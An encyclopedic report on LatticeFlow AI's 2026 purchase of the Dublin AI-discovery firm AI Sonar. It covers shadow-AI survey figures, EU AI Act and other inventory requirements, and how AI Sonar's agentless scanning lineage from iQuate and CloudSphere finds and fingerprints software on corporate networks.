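# LatticeFlow AI's acquisition of AI Sonar

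## What LatticeFlow AI bought and on what terms

LatticeFlow AI is a Swiss company that sells software for testing AI systems against laws, standards and internal rules. On 21 January 2026, during the World Economic Forum in Davos, it announced that it had acquired AI Sonar Ltd, a Dublin company whose software finds the AI systems running inside an organisation. The seller was CloudSphere Ltd, AI Sonar's sole owner. Most public information about the deal comes from the press release that LatticeFlow AI (2026) issued that day, so much of what follows is the buyer's own account.

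### The three companies

LatticeFlow AI started in 2020 as a spin-off from ETH Zurich, the Swiss technical university, according to startupticker.ch's *LatticeFlow raises 12m to fix AI data and model errors*. Its founders are Petar Tsankov (the chief executive), Pavol Bielik, Andreas Krause and Martin Vechev. Its first product looked for faults in computer-vision models and in the images used to train them. In one example the company published in 2022, a model for inspecting damaged cars had learned to treat fingers as a sign of damage, because people tend to point at scratches when they photograph them. By 2026 the company was selling what it calls evidence-based governance, which means judging compliance by test results instead of questionnaires and documents.

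CloudSphere was formed in 2020, when the Californian firm HyperGrid and the Irish firm iQuate merged, as Silicon Republic reported at the time. It sells software that maps an organisation's servers, applications and the connections between them. Before the sale, it had begun pitching the same software as a way to find unapproved AI.

AI Sonar is the least documented of the three. LatticeFlow AI describes it as a platform for large companies and independent software vendors, firms that write software for others to use. An earlier CloudSphere announcement about AI detection, preserved in CIO Influence's *CloudSphere Appoints Prominent CISO to Board, Enhancing Shadow AI Detection Capabilities*, does not mention AI Sonar by name. It attributes the detection work to Illuminate360, CloudSphere's main product.

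### The vocabulary of the deal

AI governance means the rules, roles and checks an organisation uses to control the AI it builds, buys and uses. For example, a bank might name an owner for every model, review the risks before launch and repeat its tests each year. But these checks only cover the systems that the bank knows about. An employee may paste contracts into a public chatbot, or a team may download a model onto a spare server without telling anyone. AI tools and systems that people use without their organisation's approval or knowledge are called shadow AI.

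AI discovery tries to find all of this automatically, without relying on anyone to report it. The findings go into an AI inventory (LatticeFlow AI also calls it a catalogue), a maintained list of the organisation's AI systems with the owner, purpose and components of each. The company says its combined product will cover generative AI, which produces text or images; agentic AI, which takes actions; and "traditional" AI, such as a model that scores loan applications.

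LatticeFlow AI wants to combine on-premises (on-prem) software, which runs on an organisation's own machines, with software as a service (SaaS), which runs on the vendor's side and reaches customers over the internet. With this combination, according to TechDefused's *LatticeFlow AI buys AI Sonar to expand enterprise oversight of artificial intelligence*, a company scans the AI inside its own data centres and manages policies, reporting and compliance from a central platform.

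The arrangement should appeal to banks and hospitals because they can keep their models and data on their own premises. But the on-premises part must send some data to the SaaS part, presumably at least the inventory entries and test results. A list of every AI system in a bank and its weaknesses is itself sensitive. LatticeFlow AI called the arrangement "fully private and secure" but did not specify in the release which data leave the premises or who can read them.

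### What changed hands

LatticeFlow AI took full ownership of AI Sonar's platform, intellectual property and engineering operations. Dublin became the company's third research and development office, after Zurich and Sofia. The Sofia office dates from 2022, when the company expanded next to INSAIT, a research institute in the city, according to INSAIT's *LatticeFlow*. The AI Sonar engineers were to keep developing their product in Dublin as part of LatticeFlow AI's plans.

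Paul Mansfield, formerly CloudSphere's chief technology officer, was to join LatticeFlow AI and lead the combined engineering group. Giving such a large role to someone arriving with an acquisition suggests that LatticeFlow AI was buying people as well as code, and that it meant discovery to be more than an add-on. Bielik was LatticeFlow's chief technology officer in 2022, and the company did not explain how Mansfield's job would relate to that one.

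More importantly, the release does not specify what CloudSphere kept. If Illuminate360 was already finding AI applications before the sale, AI Sonar may well share some of its scanning technology. CloudSphere could have transferred that technology entirely, kept it and licensed it to LatticeFlow AI, or transferred it but kept a copy. Under a licence, LatticeFlow AI would depend on CloudSphere for part of its product. If CloudSphere kept a copy, it could go on selling something similar. The release mentions neither Illuminate360 nor any licence. The phrase "full ownership" suggests an outright transfer, but it covers only what belonged to AI Sonar in the first place.

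### Whether the deal closed

Some notices described the purchase as still to come. One of them, Nordic 9's *LatticeFlow in switzerland to purchase AI Sonar of Ireland* (2026), is dated 7 January, two weeks before the announcement. That date is weak evidence, because the entry is a single line from a deal-tracking service and no other account has the deal becoming public before Davos.

LatticeFlow AI announced "the acquisition" and wrote in the present tense that it "assumes full ownership". It mentioned no pending approval or later closing date. MergerLinks' *LatticeFlow AI completed the acquisition of AI Sonar from CloudSphere* (2026), an entry in a database of mergers, marks the deal as both announced and completed. The entry quotes Tsankov's statement from the release at length, so MergerLinks may not have confirmed the closing separately. Still, the two sources agree and no solid evidence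 contradicts them, so LatticeFlow AI had probably bought the company by the time it announced the deal, or very soon afterwards.

### What the companies have not disclosed

MergerLinks notes that the parties did not disclose financial terms. The undisclosed terms include the price and whether LatticeFlow AI paid in cash, in its own shares or in instalments tied to later results. The release does not give AI Sonar's revenue or headcount, so the size of the "engineering operations" is unclear. LatticeFlow AI also did not name any AI Sonar customers.

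LatticeFlow's funding history is weak evidence about the price. The company had raised $14.8 million in total by October 2022, including a $12 million round that month, and a company of that size does not usually spend very large sums of cash on another firm. But it may have raised more money in the following three years, and it could have paid in shares instead of cash.

The Companies Registration Office's *Annual Report 2025* describes the office as the central repository of the information that Irish companies must by law make public. Neither LatticeFlow AI nor the reporters who covered the deal cited a filing there for AI Sonar Ltd or CloudSphere Ltd, so the incorporation dates, directors and formal change of ownership remain unconfirmed in this report.

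The incorporation date would be the most useful of these. If AI Sonar Ltd had existed for years, LatticeFlow AI bought an established business. If CloudSphere created it a few months before the sale, the company was probably set up to hold a product and a team that CloudSphere wanted to sell. CloudSphere's earlier announcement doesn't use the name AI Sonar, which makes the second possibility slightly more likely, though the company may have existed before it was mentioned publicly.

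### A shared investor

The buyer and seller share an investor, Atlantic Bridge, a technology investment firm with an office in Dublin. Its ties to the seller's side go back to at least 2018, when it co-led a $25 million round for HyperGrid. In 2020 it led CloudSphere's $15 million round, and its managing partner, Kevin Dillon, was then also CloudSphere's executive board chair, according to CloudSphere (2020). In October 2022 it led LatticeFlow's $12 million round with OpenOcean, another venture capital firm. The companies' own announcements confirm the CloudSphere and LatticeFlow investments.

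How the shared investor affected the sale is much less certain. An investor in both firms would know that one has a discovery product and the other lacks one, and could introduce the two chief executives. That would be an ordinary way for such a deal to begin, but it would make the deal weaker evidence of how the market valued AI Sonar. The price in an open sale with several bidders gives some indication of what a product is worth, whereas a sale between two companies in the same portfolio may have no rival bidders and may partly be a way for the investor to consolidate its holdings.

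None of this shows that Atlantic Bridge arranged the sale or that the price favoured either side. Both companies had other shareholders with reason to object to a bad deal. OpenOcean and FPV Ventures had invested in LatticeFlow, and ST Engineering's venture arm had backed CloudSphere alongside Atlantic Bridge.

It is uncertain whether Atlantic Bridge still held both stakes in January 2026. Its list of past exits included neither company in November 2025, which suggests it still held them, but the list had 24 names and the firm claimed more than 30 exits. The absence of the AI Sonar sale from Atlantic Bridge's news page means little, because the page has no items between early October 2025 and early February 2026. LatticeFlow AI did not mention the shared investor in its release.

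### Why LatticeFlow AI said it was buying

Tsankov's main argument is that "AI governance cannot work without visibility." In its modest form this is hard to dispute, since nobody can test a system without knowing that it exists. The company added that AI now enters organisations by several routes, including vendors' software and employees, and that security, compliance and legal teams react to problems only after a system is in use. An up-to-date inventory would let these teams apply the same controls everywhere and step in earlier.

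Tsankov also claimed, more contestably, that AI governance is a technical discipline like cybersecurity and belongs in the technology itself, "not managed through paper checklists or dashboards". This is the approach LatticeFlow AI sells. A compliance officer might reply that software cannot decide who is accountable for a model or whether the organisation should use it.

The company also justified the purchase by citing a shift from a handful of AI deployments to "hundreds of thousands". It gave no source for the number and did not make clear whether it meant a single large organisation or the whole market.

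The acquisition also has a simpler commercial reason, which the company did not state. A firm that tests AI systems can only test the ones its customers bring to it. Software that finds systems a customer had forgotten or never knew about creates more work for the testing product.

### What it promised

LatticeFlow AI made the following commitments in January 2026:

1. It would keep offering AI Sonar under the AI Sonar name.
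2. The AI Sonar engineers would continue to develop the discovery platform, with full integration into LatticeFlow AI's product roadmap.
3. Dublin would be its third research and development office, with Mansfield at the head of the combined engineering group.
4. It would introduce an "end-to-end" product that joins on-premises discovery and testing to governance run centrally as SaaS.
5. That product would cover generative, agentic and traditional AI.
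6. Discovery would be live, across both cloud and on-premises systems, and would keep the inventory continuously up to date.
7. Each system in the inventory would link to the evidence from LatticeFlow AI's technical evaluations, its repeatable tests of how an AI system behaves.
8. Workflows would connect discovery to governance frameworks (the laws, standards and guidelines that set requirements for AI) and to technical controls.
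9. Monitoring would continue after the first assessment.

The promises about the name, the team and the office are easy to check, but the product promises are vaguer. A "link" between an inventory entry and a test result could mean that the software recognises a newly found system, picks suitable tests and runs them, which would be a significant feature. It could also just mean that someone pastes a report into a field.

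When LatticeFlow AI announced the acquisition, the combined product was still a plan with no delivery date. The company wrote in its release that it "will introduce" the product, but described AI Sonar as already able to link each system to LatticeFlow AI's test evidence. The Business Wire copy has the same mix of tenses. Some coverage used only the present tense. In The Recursive's *Bulgarian-Founded LatticeFlow AI Acquires AI Sonar to Deliver Secure AI Governance*, the company "introduces" the joint offering and the combined platform "provides" insight into risk. In July 2026, LatticeFlow AI launched a single platform to discover, evaluate and govern AI risk, according to *LatticeFlow AI Launches a Single Platform to Control AI Risk* (2026).

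## Why organisations want a list of their AI systems

LatticeFlow AI wrote when it announced the purchase that "AI adoption is outpacing governance," but gave no figures. The claim is both that organisations use AI they have not approved or recorded and that their controls are not keeping up. Surveys from 2025 and 2026 lend some support to both parts, but the best-known figures come from a company that sells security products, and they do not establish how much unrecorded AI a typical organisation has.

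### How AI goes unlisted

The most familiar case is employees using public chatbots. The company hasn't bought or installed anything, so its purchasing and IT departments have no record of the use. Employers often tolerate this. According to CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, many organisations have stopped their security teams from blocking AI tools in general, for fear of slowing down experiments. Whether a tolerated chatbot counts as shadow AI depends on whether the employer's silence amounts to approval.

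Suppliers also add AI to software that a company already uses. A customer-service program may gain an assistant in a routine update, and that assistant may be able to read everything the old program could. CrowdStrike points out that the tool has already been approved but the new AI capability has not. A staff policy on chatbots won't help, because no employee has broken a rule. Someone has to notice the update, or the contract has to require the supplier to announce it.

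Finally, internal teams deploy their own models and AI agents. An agent needs an account or a digital key to change a customer record, for example. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) describes these "non-human identities" as hard to inventory and often highly privileged. An agent may have the approval of the team's manager and only be missing from the central list.

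In IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, 13% of 600 organisations, or about 78, had a security incident involving an AI model or application. Of these, 29% traced it to a supplier's online service, 19% to a supplier's software running on their own machines, 26% to a model they had trained themselves and 26% to an open-source model. The sample is small, and the figures include AI that the organisations knew about, but they suggest that a list of the chatbots staff use would leave out much of the AI involved in such incidents.

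### What IBM measured

The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, carries out the interviews for IBM's annual breach report, and IBM sponsors the work, analyses the data and publishes the results. For the 2025 edition, Ponemon studied organisations that had suffered a data breach between March 2024 and February 2025. When asked "Has your organization experienced a security incident involving shadow AI?", 20% said yes, 69% said no and 11% were unsure.

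This 20% is the share of organisations reporting incidents that involved shadow AI, in a sample where every organisation had already suffered a breach. The share of these organisations with some shadow AI was almost certainly higher, since most unapproved use presumably never causes an incident that anyone notices.

The 2026 edition covers breaches between March 2025 and February 2026 (IBM, 2026). The share reporting a shadow AI incident rose to 43%. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026) gives the fullest account of the new results, which the table compares with the 2025 figures.

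| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations studied, all of them breached | 600 | 602 |
| People interviewed | 3,470 | 3,558 |
| Security incident involving shadow AI | 20% | 43% |
| Average cost of a breach involving shadow AI | $4.63m | $5.39m |
| Average cost of all breaches | $4.44m | $4.99m |
| AI governance policy in place | 37% | 32% |
| Policy still in development | 22% | 33% |
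| No policy at all | 41% | 35% |

The jump from 20% to 43% could reflect more unapproved use, better detection or wider familiarity with the term. Ponemon also draws a new sample each year, so the figures do not track the same companies. Some real growth still seems likely, because uncertainty among the 2025 respondents can't explain the whole rise. Even if every organisation that answered "unsure" had had an incident, the 2025 figure would have been 31%.

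The policy figures support LatticeFlow AI's claim less well. Fewer organisations had a finished policy in 2026, but fewer had none, and many more were drafting one. Organisations seem to be developing governance slowly, which is a milder problem than having none.

Practical checks are rarer than policies. In 2025, 37% of the organisations surveyed had a policy, and 34% of those said they regularly audited for unapproved AI, which is about one in eight of the whole sample. Emerging Europe puts the 2026 figure for such audits at 29%.

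These percentages have wide and unknown errors. As Emerging Europe points out, Ponemon chose the sample by judgement, so no margin of error applies, and it did not test whether the organisations that declined to take part differed from the rest. Respondents were also reporting their own failures. Ponemon thinks the sample leans towards organisations with mature security programmes. If so, the governance gap is probably wider than reported.

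### What shadow AI costs

IBM's 2025 report gives two figures for the added cost of shadow AI. Breaches cost $670,000 more at organisations with a lot of shadow AI than at those with little or none, and breaches that involved a shadow AI incident cost $200,000 more than the average breach. IBM lists the $670,000 figure among its key findings, but readers who quote it as the extra cost of a shadow AI incident are using the wrong number.

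Comparing shadow AI breaches with the average breach also understates the difference in cost, because the average includes the shadow AI breaches. In 2026, shadow AI breaches averaged $5.39 million, $400,000 more than the $4.99 million average for all breaches. If 43% of breaches involved shadow AI, the other 57% must have averaged about $4.69 million, or about $700,000 less than those that did. The same calculation for 2025 gives a difference of about $240,000. These results are approximate, because they assume that the percentages and costs describe the same set of breaches.

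Neither difference shows that shadow AI caused the extra cost. An organisation that loses track of its AI may also be careless about passwords and backups. In 2025, IBM suggested that slower detection was the likely reason, but breaches involving shadow AI took only six days longer to find and contain than all breaches (247 days against 241), which doesn't explain much. Ponemon also extrapolates the costs instead of taking them from financial records.

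The more serious problem for a company deciding whether to buy AI discovery software is that these figures are costs per breach. To work out what the software is worth, the company would need to know how much shadow AI raises its chance of a breach, which cannot be estimated from a study that includes only breached organisations.

### Why the surveys disagree

Published figures on shadow AI vary so much mainly because they measure different things. A survey of staff habits counts an employee who has used an unapproved chatbot even once, but a security chief at the same company can truthfully report no incident. Software logs record visits to AI websites whether or not a manager approved them. Some surveys count only forbidden tools, while others count any tool without formal approval.

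Small changes of wording matter even within one study. IBM's 2025 report states that 63% of organisations had no governance policies to manage AI or detect shadow AI. A few pages later, it says 87% had no governance policies or processes to mitigate AI risk. The two figures cannot both be right if "governance policies" means the same thing in each, and the report does not explain the difference.

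A sponsor's interests affect which questions a survey includes and which answers appear in the press release. IBM sells identity, encryption and security automation products. Emerging Europe notes that the 2026 findings favour those products, but fairly adds that this does not make the data wrong.

CrowdStrike's figures are more striking but are much weaker evidence. One customer had 150 agents in its inventory, but CrowdStrike found over 500. Another had approved no agent development, but CrowdStrike found more than 70 active agents. The company says its consultants have not yet met an organisation with an accurate inventory.

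These anecdotes come from an announcement of a paid service for finding shadow AI, and customers who hire such consultants probably already suspect a problem. CrowdStrike did not say what it counted as an agent, or how many of the extra 350 or so were test copies, duplicates or abandoned experiments. The cases show that a company can keep an inventory in good faith and still miss most of what is running, but they don't show how often that happens.

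There is less evidence from outside the security industry. For *Operationalizing AI Guidance* (2026), Crichton, Reddy and Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology collected more than 1,200 papers, industry reports and other resources on putting AI safety, security and governance into practice. They describe a large gap between what guidance recommends and what organisations do, and say that many earlier studies found the same. They did not count unlisted systems, so their work supports only the part of LatticeFlow AI's claim about governance.

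They also attribute part of the gap to the guidance. An earlier study at the centre found 7,741 recommendations, some of them conflicting, in 52 guidance documents. Organisations may therefore be falling behind partly because they have too much advice without enough detail on how to follow it, a problem that a discovery tool would not solve.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act attaches duties to particular AI systems and roles, and leaves companies to decide how to keep track of their systems. It does not require every company to keep a full inventory of its AI, although people often claim that it does.

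The two main roles are provider and deployer. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and sells it or puts it to use under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in its work. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, which are either AI in products that already fall under EU safety law (Annex I of the Act) or AI for listed sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit scoring (Annex III).

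Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act with this year's changes marked. Under Article 26, a deployer of a high-risk system must assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it runs and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. An employer must also tell workers before using such a system on them. Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use. These are public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance.

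A company cannot do any of this for a system it does not know it has, and it must look at all its systems to tell which are high-risk. This is the best legal argument for an inventory, and for a large bank it is close to decisive. But a firm with six AI tools could sort them in an afternoon, and no rule requires it to write up the result as an inventory.

Other duties apply to more than high-risk systems. Article 5 bans the use of AI to infer employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. If a call-centre supplier adds a mood-reading feature in an update, the employer could end up using a banned system without having chosen it. Article 4 requires providers and deployers to help the staff who work with AI to understand it, which is difficult if the employer doesn't know who those staff are. Article 4 is now a weaker reason to keep a list, because companies once had to ensure,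 as best they could, a "sufficient level" of AI literacy but now need only take measures that support its development. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explain that the stricter duty did not suit every company and burdened smaller ones.

The Act does create one official list, a public EU database, but it serves a different purpose. Providers must register most Annex III systems there before selling them or putting them to use, and public authorities must register their use of such systems. A private company that buys and uses recruitment software does not have to register anything.

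A bank that builds its own credit-scoring model, however, is a provider and must register the model, because the Act's definition of "putting into service" includes a system's first use by the organisation that made it. Forgotten internal models may therefore carry more legal risk than forgotten chatbots.

Providers must also register an Annex III system that they have judged not to be high-risk. The European Commission wanted to drop this duty, but Parliament and the member states restored it with simplified content, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a briefing on the agreement. In its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomes the return of the duty but objects to the simplification. It argues that outsiders will find it hard to follow AI systems from one country to another because the database will contain less information.

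The EU has also delayed the duties for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for Annex I systems to 2 August 2028. Lawmakers cited late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The amending regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

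When LatticeFlow AI bought AI Sonar in January, the main high-risk deadline was formally about six months away. The amendment pushed it back by sixteen months, which gives customers less reason to hurry. Emerging Europe argues against waiting, saying that a company needs an inventory before it can document compliance and that "the inventory is the slow part." That seems right for large organisations, but it is practical advice, not a legal requirement.

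### Swiss, American and international guidance

FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, comes closer to expecting an inventory. Its Guidance 08/2024, issued in December 2024, describes the AI risks it had seen at banks, insurers and other firms it supervises, and what it looks for when it examines them. The guidance creates no new legal duty, but FINMA expects firms that use AI to consider how it affects their risks and to adapt their controls. Its supervisors looked at whether firms had complete AI inventories and had classified their applications by risk. A Swiss bank without an inventory would not break a specific article, but it could expect questions from its supervisor. FINMA also warned against defining AI too narrowly, since older kinds of model can carry similar risks.

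NIST, the US standards agency, has the most direct wording. Govern 1.6, an outcome in its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, calls for mechanisms to inventory AI systems, with resources that match the organisation's risk priorities. In the accompanying playbook, NIST prefers an inventory of all AI systems but accepts one that covers at least the high-risk systems. The framework is voluntary, so NIST doesn't penalise companies that ignore Govern 1.6, though a customer or a regulator might still ask about it.

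ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and auditors can certify a company against it. It requires the company to assess the risks of the AI it manages and to document the resources involved, such as data, tools and computing power. The standard has no control called an AI inventory, but an auditor would struggle to check these requirements without a list of systems. In practice, a company that wants certification will find it very hard to avoid making one. However, the company sets the scope, so a certificate may cover a single product and leave out other systems, such as chatbots used in the accounts department.

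Of the four texts, only the NIST framework, which is voluntary, explicitly calls for an inventory. FINMA expects the firms it supervises to keep one. For most other companies, the case for a full list depends on its usefulness.

### Whether a list reduces risk

An inventory can easily become one more compliance document. A team may spend months recording each system's owner, purpose and risk level, and management may then treat the finished list as proof of control even though new systems have since appeared. Tsankov's complaint about "paper checklists or dashboards" could also apply to an inventory that nobody acts on.

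IBM's data partly support this objection. In the 2025 study, 97% of the organisations that reported an incident on an AI model or application lacked proper access controls for their AI. The 2026 figure was 92%. IBM classes the 2025 incidents as involving sanctioned AI rather than shadow AI. If that label is accurate, the organisations knew about the systems and still had not secured them. A longer list would not have helped most of these companies much, but basic limits on who could use the systems might have.

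The usual reason for wanting a list is Tsankov's, that governance cannot work without visibility. Emerging Europe makes the same point about lawsuits, in which a company must preserve relevant records: "A legal hold cannot reach a system nobody knows exists." Knowing about a system is necessary for governing it, but not enough. A company that finds 500 agents and tests none of them knows more about its exposure but has not reduced it.

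A company also doesn't necessarily need a separate AI inventory, or special software to build one. Crichton and colleagues stress that AI models are software at their core, and advise organisations to reuse their existing software processes where they can. A company could add an AI column to its existing software register. That should work reasonably well for approved systems and, if suppliers are honest, for features that arrive in updates. It would do little to find chatbots in browsers or agents that a team never registered, which is where automatic discovery is most useful.

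There is a little evidence that AI governance tools reduce breach costs more than policies do. In IBM's 2025 analysis, breach costs were about $192,000 below average at companies with AI governance technology and about $147,000 below average at those with AI governance policies. But IBM looked at each factor in isolation, and well-run companies probably have both, so the difference may not be meaningful.

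An inventory is useful if each new entry gets an owner, a test and a limit on what the system can reach. This makes LatticeFlow AI's promise to link each entry to test results more important than its promise to find everything. Completeness matters too, because a partial list can falsely reassure people. CrowdStrike's customer with 150 listed agents already had an inventory and would have passed any audit that checked only whether one existed.

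## Where AI Sonar came from and how its scanning works

AI Sonar's scanning technology probably goes back to iQuate, a Dublin company founded in 2002 that sold software for finding and counting other software. Neither CloudSphere nor LatticeFlow AI has confirmed this, but iQuate became part of CloudSphere, which later owned AI Sonar, and Paul Mansfield was technology chief at both companies. The older products matter because CloudSphere published some details of how they scan, while LatticeFlow AI has published almost none for AI Sonar.

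### Counting licences

iQuate's scanner, iQSonar, helped companies work out how much Oracle, IBM and Microsoft software they were running. The price of such software often depends on details like the number of processor cores in a server, so a company with a poor inventory could face a large unexpected bill. Foxen (2015), in *iQuate iQSonar for Inventory and Discovery*, reviewed version 3, which iQuate had released in June 2014. At that time iQuate had fewer than 100 customers.

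The review appeared on The ITAM Review, a trade site about managing IT assets, and vendors paid to take part. The site warns that it did not do a rigorous technical study, and Foxen attributes many of the technical points to iQuate. The review is therefore better evidence of what iQuate claimed than of how well the scanner worked.

Scanners typically identified a machine by its hostname, which is its name on the network, or its MAC address, a number attached to its network hardware. If either changes, the machine may appear in the inventory twice. iQuate said that it had instead picked out attributes that do not change for each type of platform or application. Its own ranking algorithm, which it did not disclose, turned these into a unique identifier.

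Foxen liked the scanner overall but criticised its lack of cloud monitoring. In a blurb printed in the same review, iQuate promised visibility of "physical, clustered and cloud-based assets". Both could be right, because a scanner can log in to a rented cloud server much as it would to a local one without seeing cloud subscriptions or pay-per-use services, which Foxen wanted it to cover. iQSonar could list desktop computers but could not measure how much people used the software on them.

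Oracle provided one outside check on iQSonar's accuracy. A former iQuate employee who led the work wrote in The ITAM Review's *Oracle Tool Verification* that iQuate's tool was the first Oracle verified. The employee cautioned that verification covers only the inventory data, meaning that the tool's output for a given database matches Oracle's. It does not test how many databases iQSonar would have found by itself, which matters more for shadow AI.

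### Mapping applications for the cloud

iQuate later sold the same kind of scanning to companies that were moving to the cloud. These companies need a dependency map, a record of which applications, servers and data sources connect to one another. If a company moves its payroll program and leaves the payroll database behind, the program may slow down or stop. An undated brief from iQuate offers iQSonar for this purpose, across physical data centres and private and public clouds, with links to other companies' products such as ServiceNow.

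In December 2017 iQuate launched iQCloud, a product for such mapping. Patrick McNally, the chief executive, called it "Discovery and Service Mapping 2.0", according to Software Magazine's *iQuate Announces the Release of iQCloud* (2017). It showed the services a business runs together with the machines they run on. iQuate claimed that the product cut weeks or months of manual work to minutes or hours.

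In March 2019, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) chose iQCloud's discovery software as a core part of Right Mix Advisor, an HPE offering that helped large organisations decide which applications to move to a public cloud, run in a private one or keep on their premises. Mansfield, already iQuate's chief technology officer, said in TMCnet's *iQuate Delivers the Right Mix of Hybrid Cloud with Hewlett Packard Enterprise* (2019) that work which once took customers months now took weeks. That is much slower than the 2017 claim, but Mansfield was describing a study of a whole IT estate. HPE's choice is the best sign that a large outside company thought the technology worth building on, although the announcement contains no measurements.

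iQuate merged with HyperGrid in July 2020 to form CloudSphere, and McNally became its chief executive. HyperGrid's software managed the cost and security of cloud services, and iQuate contributed the discovery and mapping. CloudSphere used the maps to group cloud resources by application, so a customer could see what its payroll system cost instead of reading separate bills for forty servers. This filled much of the gap that Foxen had pointed out.

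CloudSphere kept the old scanner, iQSonar. The company's *Customer Support Knowledge Base* lists an article, last modified in September 2023, on installing a new version of it.

CloudSphere's newer product, Illuminate360, also scans without installed agents and maps applications. SoftwareOne's reseller listing, *Illuminate360*, calls the scanning "zero-knowledge", which here presumably means that the customer need not say in advance what is on the network. The product covers both off-the-shelf and in-house applications and groups them by the business service they support. It stores the results in a "Knowledge Graph", a database of things and the links between them, which a language model can use to answer questions about the customer's IT.

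AWS Marketplace's *Cyber Asset Management (CAM) Platform*, a listing for another CloudSphere product, gives the closest thing to a public figure for how complete the maps are. In one of the assessment packages listed there, CloudSphere promises automated mapping for at least 50% of the servers in scope. That 50% includes servers whose mapping is only "suggested" and servers marked "N/A", and the customer has to supply or validate some of the data. This is a minimum in a sales listing, and the product may usually map far more. Still, CloudSphere evidently did not want to promise that software alone could map a customer's whole IT estate.

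### The turn to shadow AI

CloudSphere announced its move into shadow AI when Paul Haywood, a former security chief of the insurance broker Willis Towers Watson, joined its board. CIO Influence gives no date for the announcement, but it was most likely made in 2024 or 2025. It mentions agentic AI, a phrase the industry took up widely in 2024, and CloudSphere sold AI Sonar in January 2026.

John Foster, by then CloudSphere's chief executive, spoke of Haywood's value "as we enhance Illuminate360", which suggests the AI detection was unfinished. CloudSphere planned to find AI applications and the network around them with the scanning it already used for everything else. This makes technical sense because a language model on a company server runs inside an ordinary program, with files and network connections like any other. A scanner that can find a database mainly needs new things to recognise.

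The creation of AI Sonar is harder to date. The Haywood announcement does not use the name, so the brand, at least, probably came after the appointment.

AI Sonar likely inherited at least expertise from iQSonar, and quite possibly code. CloudSphere owned iQSonar and still supported it in 2023, the work stayed in Dublin, and Mansfield has worked at iQuate, CloudSphere and LatticeFlow AI. The similar names are weaker evidence, because "sonar" is an obvious name for a tool that sends out signals and listens for replies. Rapid7, an unrelated security company, also uses it for the internet-scanning project described in its *Working with Project Sonar*. CloudSphere could instead have written a new scanner and given it a familiar name.

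### Finding the machine

Agentless scanning inspects machines over the network without installing a small monitoring program, called an agent, on each one. (These agents are unrelated to AI agents.) Foxen saw this as an advantage because users sometimes remove agents from their machines. The advantage is greater for shadow AI, since a team that sets up a server in secret is unlikely to install the company's monitoring program on it.

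In an invented example, the claims team at an insurer installs a language model on a spare server to summarise customers' letters and does not tell the IT department. The server's address is 10.4.7.23. The program that runs the model waits for requests on port 8000, a numbered channel for network connections. The program gets the letters from a claims database on another machine.

CloudSphere's *IP Discovery iQSonar* describes the first steps of an iQSonar scan. An administrator chooses a single address, a subnet (a block of neighbouring addresses) or a range. The scanner pings each address, sending a short message to see if a device replies. If one does, the scanner checks which basic ports it is listening on. At the insurer, the administrator scans 10.4.7.0 to 10.4.7.255, and the claims team's server replies.

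The administrator needs to know which address ranges to scan, but doesn't need a list of machines. If nobody enters the range that includes the server, the scanner never contacts it. The scanner may also miss the server if a firewall blocks pings, unless it has another way to check that address.

Scanning also takes time, particularly at addresses where nothing replies. Red Hat, an American software company, does not sell AI detection in its Asset Discovery tool, but it describes agentless scanning in unusual detail. By default, the tool waits up to 30 seconds for each machine, so trying 65,536 silent addresses one at a time would take almost 23 days. Making 100 connections at a time would reduce that to about five and a half hours but put more load on the network and the scanning machine. Red Hat limits the number of simultaneous connections for this reason, and CloudSphere has a support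 article on managing network load.

### Looking inside

A scanner can collect much more information by logging in to a machine than by probing it from outside. CloudSphere's *Scan Job needs a credential* describes how the company's scan engine does this. On Windows, the engine collects information about running processes through WMI, Microsoft's remote management system. On Unix and Linux, it logs in through SSH or Telnet and runs various commands. CloudSphere recommends SSH, which encrypts the password.

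An agentless scan can still leave traces on the target. CloudSphere's Windows method, for example, creates a temporary file there, so the scanner's account needs write permission. Red Hat promises that its tool only reads. Scanners generally also check installed packages, configuration files and open ports, but how much of this AI Sonar does is not public.

If the insurer's IT department originally set up the spare server, its standard account may still work. The scanner could then find the running model program and perhaps the model itself, a file of many gigabytes. But if the claims team wiped the machine and created its own accounts, the login would fail and the scanner would detect only that port 8000 is open at 10.4.7.23. This is an awkward limit for a product that looks for shadow AI, because IT is least likely to have a password for the machines it knows least about.

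A good scanner reports such failures. Red Hat lists unreachable machines separately in its report and fills missing fields with "Unknown" and a reason, such as insufficient privileges. At the insurer, an entry like that could prompt someone to check the server, which a blank field probably wouldn't do.

The passwords are a risk, because anyone who steals them from the scanner may be able to log in to every machine it scans. CloudSphere advises customers to use a firewall and limit the trust between the scanner's part of the network and the parts it inspects. Its support articles also cover CyberArk, a product that stores passwords in a protected vault.

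### Recognising the software

The scanner then uses fingerprints to identify what it has found. *Method and apparatus for remote discovery of software applications* (Sutler, 2008), a patent that Computer Associates filed in 2003, defines an application fingerprint as a combination of side effects that identifies a program. It is not an iQuate patent, but it explains the general idea. Each fingerprint consists of tests, which might check whether a certain port is open, whether a certain web page contains expected text, or whether the machine shares a particular folder. If the machine passes the tests, the scanner infers that the program is there.

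An open port 8000 on the claims team's server would be weak evidence that it runs a language model, because many ordinary web programs use that port. A page on that port listing the available language models would be much stronger evidence, and could include the model's name. If the program accepted requests only from its own machine, an outside probe would find neither the port nor the page, so the scanner would have to log in and recognise the process or its files.

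Some matches are therefore more certain than others. For some products, Red Hat labels a finding "potential" or "confirmed", and the same labels would suit AI discovery. A scanner that reports every open port 8000 as AI will send the IT department too many false alarms, while one that reports only confirmed matches will miss some systems.

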